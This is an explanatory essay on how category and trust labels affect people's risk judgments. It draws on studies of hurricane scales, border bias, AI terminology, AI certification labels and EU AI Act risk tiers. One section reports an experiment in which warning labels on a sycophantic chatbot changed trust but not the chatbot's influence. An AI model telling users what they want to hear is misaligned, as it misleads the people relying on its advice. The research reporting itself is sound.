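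The categories therefore both alarmed and reassured people, but the reassuring effect was larger. This may be partly because an average rating of 4.1 out of 5 leaves little room to rise. Mol and colleagues suggest that an eight-foot surge sounds frightening until a warning calls it Category 2. They want more research on the drop for Category 3 storms, because many people use that category to decide when to leave.

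The new scale also helped people identify the main hazard. Those who saw it got an average of 3.7 storms out of ten right, compared with 1.3 for those who saw the wind scale. Wind was the main hazard in only two storms, so someone who always answered "wind" would have scored 2. The improvement probably came from the separate ratings, which work like a capability profile, rather than from the overall category. People who saw them still got most of the answers wrong, although the highest rating usually matched the main hazard.

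The experiment measured intentions, and what people do in a real storm is harder to study. Hurricane Sally brought about 30 inches of rain in 2020 as a Category 2 storm. In a survey that Mol and colleagues cite, some residents said they typically evacuate only for Category 3 and above, and many said the rain had surprised them. In Guzzo's *USF professor leads push for hurricane scale to include storm surge*, Jennifer Collins, who helped develop the new scale, says people frequently decide whether to evacuate based on a storm's category. Bloemendaal, de Moel and colleagues write in *Adequately Reflecting the Severity of Tropical Cyclones* that the wind scale also influences evacuation strategies and humanitarian responses.

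This is the best evidence that a category affects what people do, but it relies largely on people's own accounts of their decisions. It doesn't show how many more would have left if Sally had been rated Category 5 on another scale.

The US National Hurricane Center focuses its forecasts on each hazard instead of the storm's category. Its spokesperson explained to WLRN (2025), a public radio station in Florida, that it would be hard to capture several hazards in one scale.

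### Lines on a map

Categories unrelated to a hazard can also reassure people. In *Border Bias* (2010), the psychologists Arul and Himanshu Mishra found that people see less risk from a disaster in another state than from an equally distant one in their own. The Mishras argue that people treat state borders as physical barriers.

*Border Bias*, a summary for general readers from the Association for Psychological Science, describes two of the experiments. In one, volunteers from 32 states imagined choosing between a mountain home in Washington and one in Oregon. They learned of an earthquake 200 miles from both homes, and judged the home in the same state as the earthquake to be significantly riskier.

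In the other experiment, residents of Salt Lake City read about a planned radioactive waste site 165 miles away. When the site was in neighbouring Nevada, they saw much more risk if their map showed the state border as a light dotted line than if it showed a thick dark one. This experiment is more convincing because the thickness of a line on a map cannot change the danger, whereas a state border could matter for some risks, since states have different laws and inspectors.

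Later tests suggest that the effect is fragile. *Closer Than You Think* (Gardiner, 2015), a student project in Massachusetts, showed people maps with one home in Massachusetts and another in New Hampshire. With no hazard on the map, 58% chose the Massachusetts home. When the map showed a fracking site in Massachusetts, equally far from both homes, only 38% did. The difference was much smaller when the site was in New Hampshire, where 52% chose the New Hampshire home, compared with 59% when there was no site. Each group had only 50 to 73 people.

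In a 2017 conference poster, *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Bourget, Carlson and colleagues reported that the bias disappeared when they treated the answers as a continuous measure instead of a choice between two options. If they are right, a border may only affect decisions when the two options are otherwise equal.

People might similarly feel safer about an AI model just below a legal compute threshold than about a nearly identical one just above it. The border experiments make this plausible but didn't test it.

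### Words for AI

Even the choice between "AI" and "algorithm" can affect judgments. In the first of two experiments in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021), 397 people each saw one of ten terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "computer program" or "robot", and rated what it referred to. The term explained 44% of the variation in ratings of familiarity, 18% in ratings of competence and 11% in ratings of complexity.

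These differences may be reasonable, because participants had only the term to judge by, and a computer and a robot are different things. When the researchers asked how well the system would do 13 tasks compared with a human, the term made no significant difference to their answers.

In the second experiment, 622 participants read about a system that either assigned maintenance work to a worker called Chris or evaluated his calls with customers, without human involvement. Apart from the task, only the name of the decision-maker changed, and one version named a human manager instead of a system.

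Overall, people trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence", and they thought the algorithm and the statistical model were fairer. But the effect depended on the task. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of any term for evaluating a worker and the worst for assigning his work. Terminology showed no effect on answers to a longer set of questions about whether the procedure was fair.

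The words compared in this experiment are not ranked, so it cannot show what happens when a system moves up a level. It also measured trust and fairness, and people can distrust a system without thinking it is dangerous. A company that calls its product an algorithm instead of AI may gain some trust, but the experiment gives little reason to expect the same gain for every product.

### Labels that vouch for AI

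Certification labels are meant to change people's judgments, because they show that someone has checked a product. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) asked 302 people in Switzerland to rate their trust in AI systems from 0 to 100, before and after learning that the systems had a digital trust label. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for high-stakes uses, such as medical diagnosis, and from 66.7 to 73.3 for low-stakes ones, such as recommending music. The researchers call these effects small to medium.

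The study had no comparison group that rated the systems twice without seeing a label. Some participants may have raised their ratings because they guessed what the researchers expected. The label's criteria covered security, data protection, reliability of service and fair treatment of users, but not how often the AI was right. In separate interviews with 12 people, some warned that a label without this information could lead to "blind trust".

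Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, comes closer to testing a ranked scale. She showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a red, yellow or green label for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness. She assigned the labels at random, so the products' appearance could not explain the results. Trust, acceptance and intention to use the products all rose with the level on the label. Products without a label got about the same ratings as those with a yellow one.

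Participants who rated their own knowledge of AI highly reacted more strongly to the labels, trusting green products more and red ones less. This could be reasonable, since the instructions said the colours showed how well a product met the European Commission's criteria for trustworthy AI. A label misleads people only if they draw a conclusion it doesn't support, such as taking a green label for data protection to mean that a model cannot help a terrorist.

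*Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) found in interviews that people valued AI labels but disagreed about whether companies should certify themselves. It also cites one earlier study in which trust labels increased trust in AI and another that found no evidence of an increase. These results may differ because labels work best for products that people already find moderately trustworthy.

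### The missing test of risk tiers

Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, surveyed about 1,400 people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States. Each person read descriptions of four of 48 AI systems and rated the risk each posed to rights and values such as health, privacy and democracy. On average, people considered all 48 moderately risky. These included a tool that summarises books, which the Act puts in its lowest tier, and a system that helps police predict crimes from people's personalities, which the Act bans.

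They did rate the banned and high-risk systems as riskier than the minimal-risk ones for several rights, including health and safety. But for those rights they did not clearly distinguish the banned systems from the high-risk ones. They generally opposed outright bans and wanted rules for every system.

The study shows that the public doesn't sort AI systems the way the Act does. But the participants never saw the names of the tiers, so it cannot show how those names affect people's judgments. Someone who thinks a book summariser is moderately risky might change their mind on learning that it is officially "minimal risk", or might conclude that the law is too lax.

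In a simple, direct test of whether labels change risk judgments, researchers could give everyone the same description of an AI system, randomly label it "high risk", "minimal risk" or not at all, and ask how dangerous it seems. No published experiment appears to have done this with the EU AI Act's tiers.

### From judgment to conduct

A label can change what people think of an AI system without changing how much it influences them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Some saw no label, and the others saw one of three increasingly severe labels: that they were talking to an AI, that it was sycophantic, or how that could affect them.

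The mildest label made no detectable difference. The other two lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, and trust in its performance by 0.11. An effect of 0.11 is small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 54% of people who saw no label would trust the chatbot's performance more than the average person who saw one of these two labels. The most severe warning was no more effective than the middle one on these measures.

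People who saw the two stronger warnings also said they were slightly less likely to use the chatbot again, but the labels had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. This is a problem for anyone who hopes a higher danger rating will make users more careful. It is only one experiment, though, and a warning about flattery may work differently from one about hacking.

It is also hard to show that labels influence policy by changing what officials believe. Langer and colleagues note that newspapers write about "algorithms", "intelligent systems" and "robotic systems", and that the European Commission's ethics guidelines switch between similar terms. This variation doesn't show that any word changed a reader's or lawmaker's mind. To find out whether AI levels change minds, researchers would have to record how press reports and legislative hearings use them, then compare the decisions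 of people who did and didn't rely on the levels.

Levels can affect what people do even when they don't change how anyone judges risk, because some laws attach duties to them. California, for example, ties crash-reporting duties for autonomous cars to their level of automation.

### When simple labels help

Simple labels can also improve decisions. Pfeuffer's participants understood a coloured label without reading a technical report, which few people will do before buying a voice assistant. In the hurricane experiment, people who recognised rain as the main hazard were about 15 percentage points more likely to plan to use sandbags. This is only a correlation, and the new scale's direct effect on sandbag use was too small to meet the study's strict standard of evidence. The researchers still conclude that forecasters should strongly consider a scale that covers all the main hazards.

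CISPA, a German research centre for information security, reports on a study of labels on AI-generated images that combined focus groups with a large online survey. The labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with labelled images, but also more likely to doubt true claims with labelled images and to trust false claims whose images had no label.

Danger ratings for AI models might have a similar side effect. If people get used to seeing "Critical" on the most dangerous models, they may take a missing rating as a sign of safety, even when nobody has tested the model.
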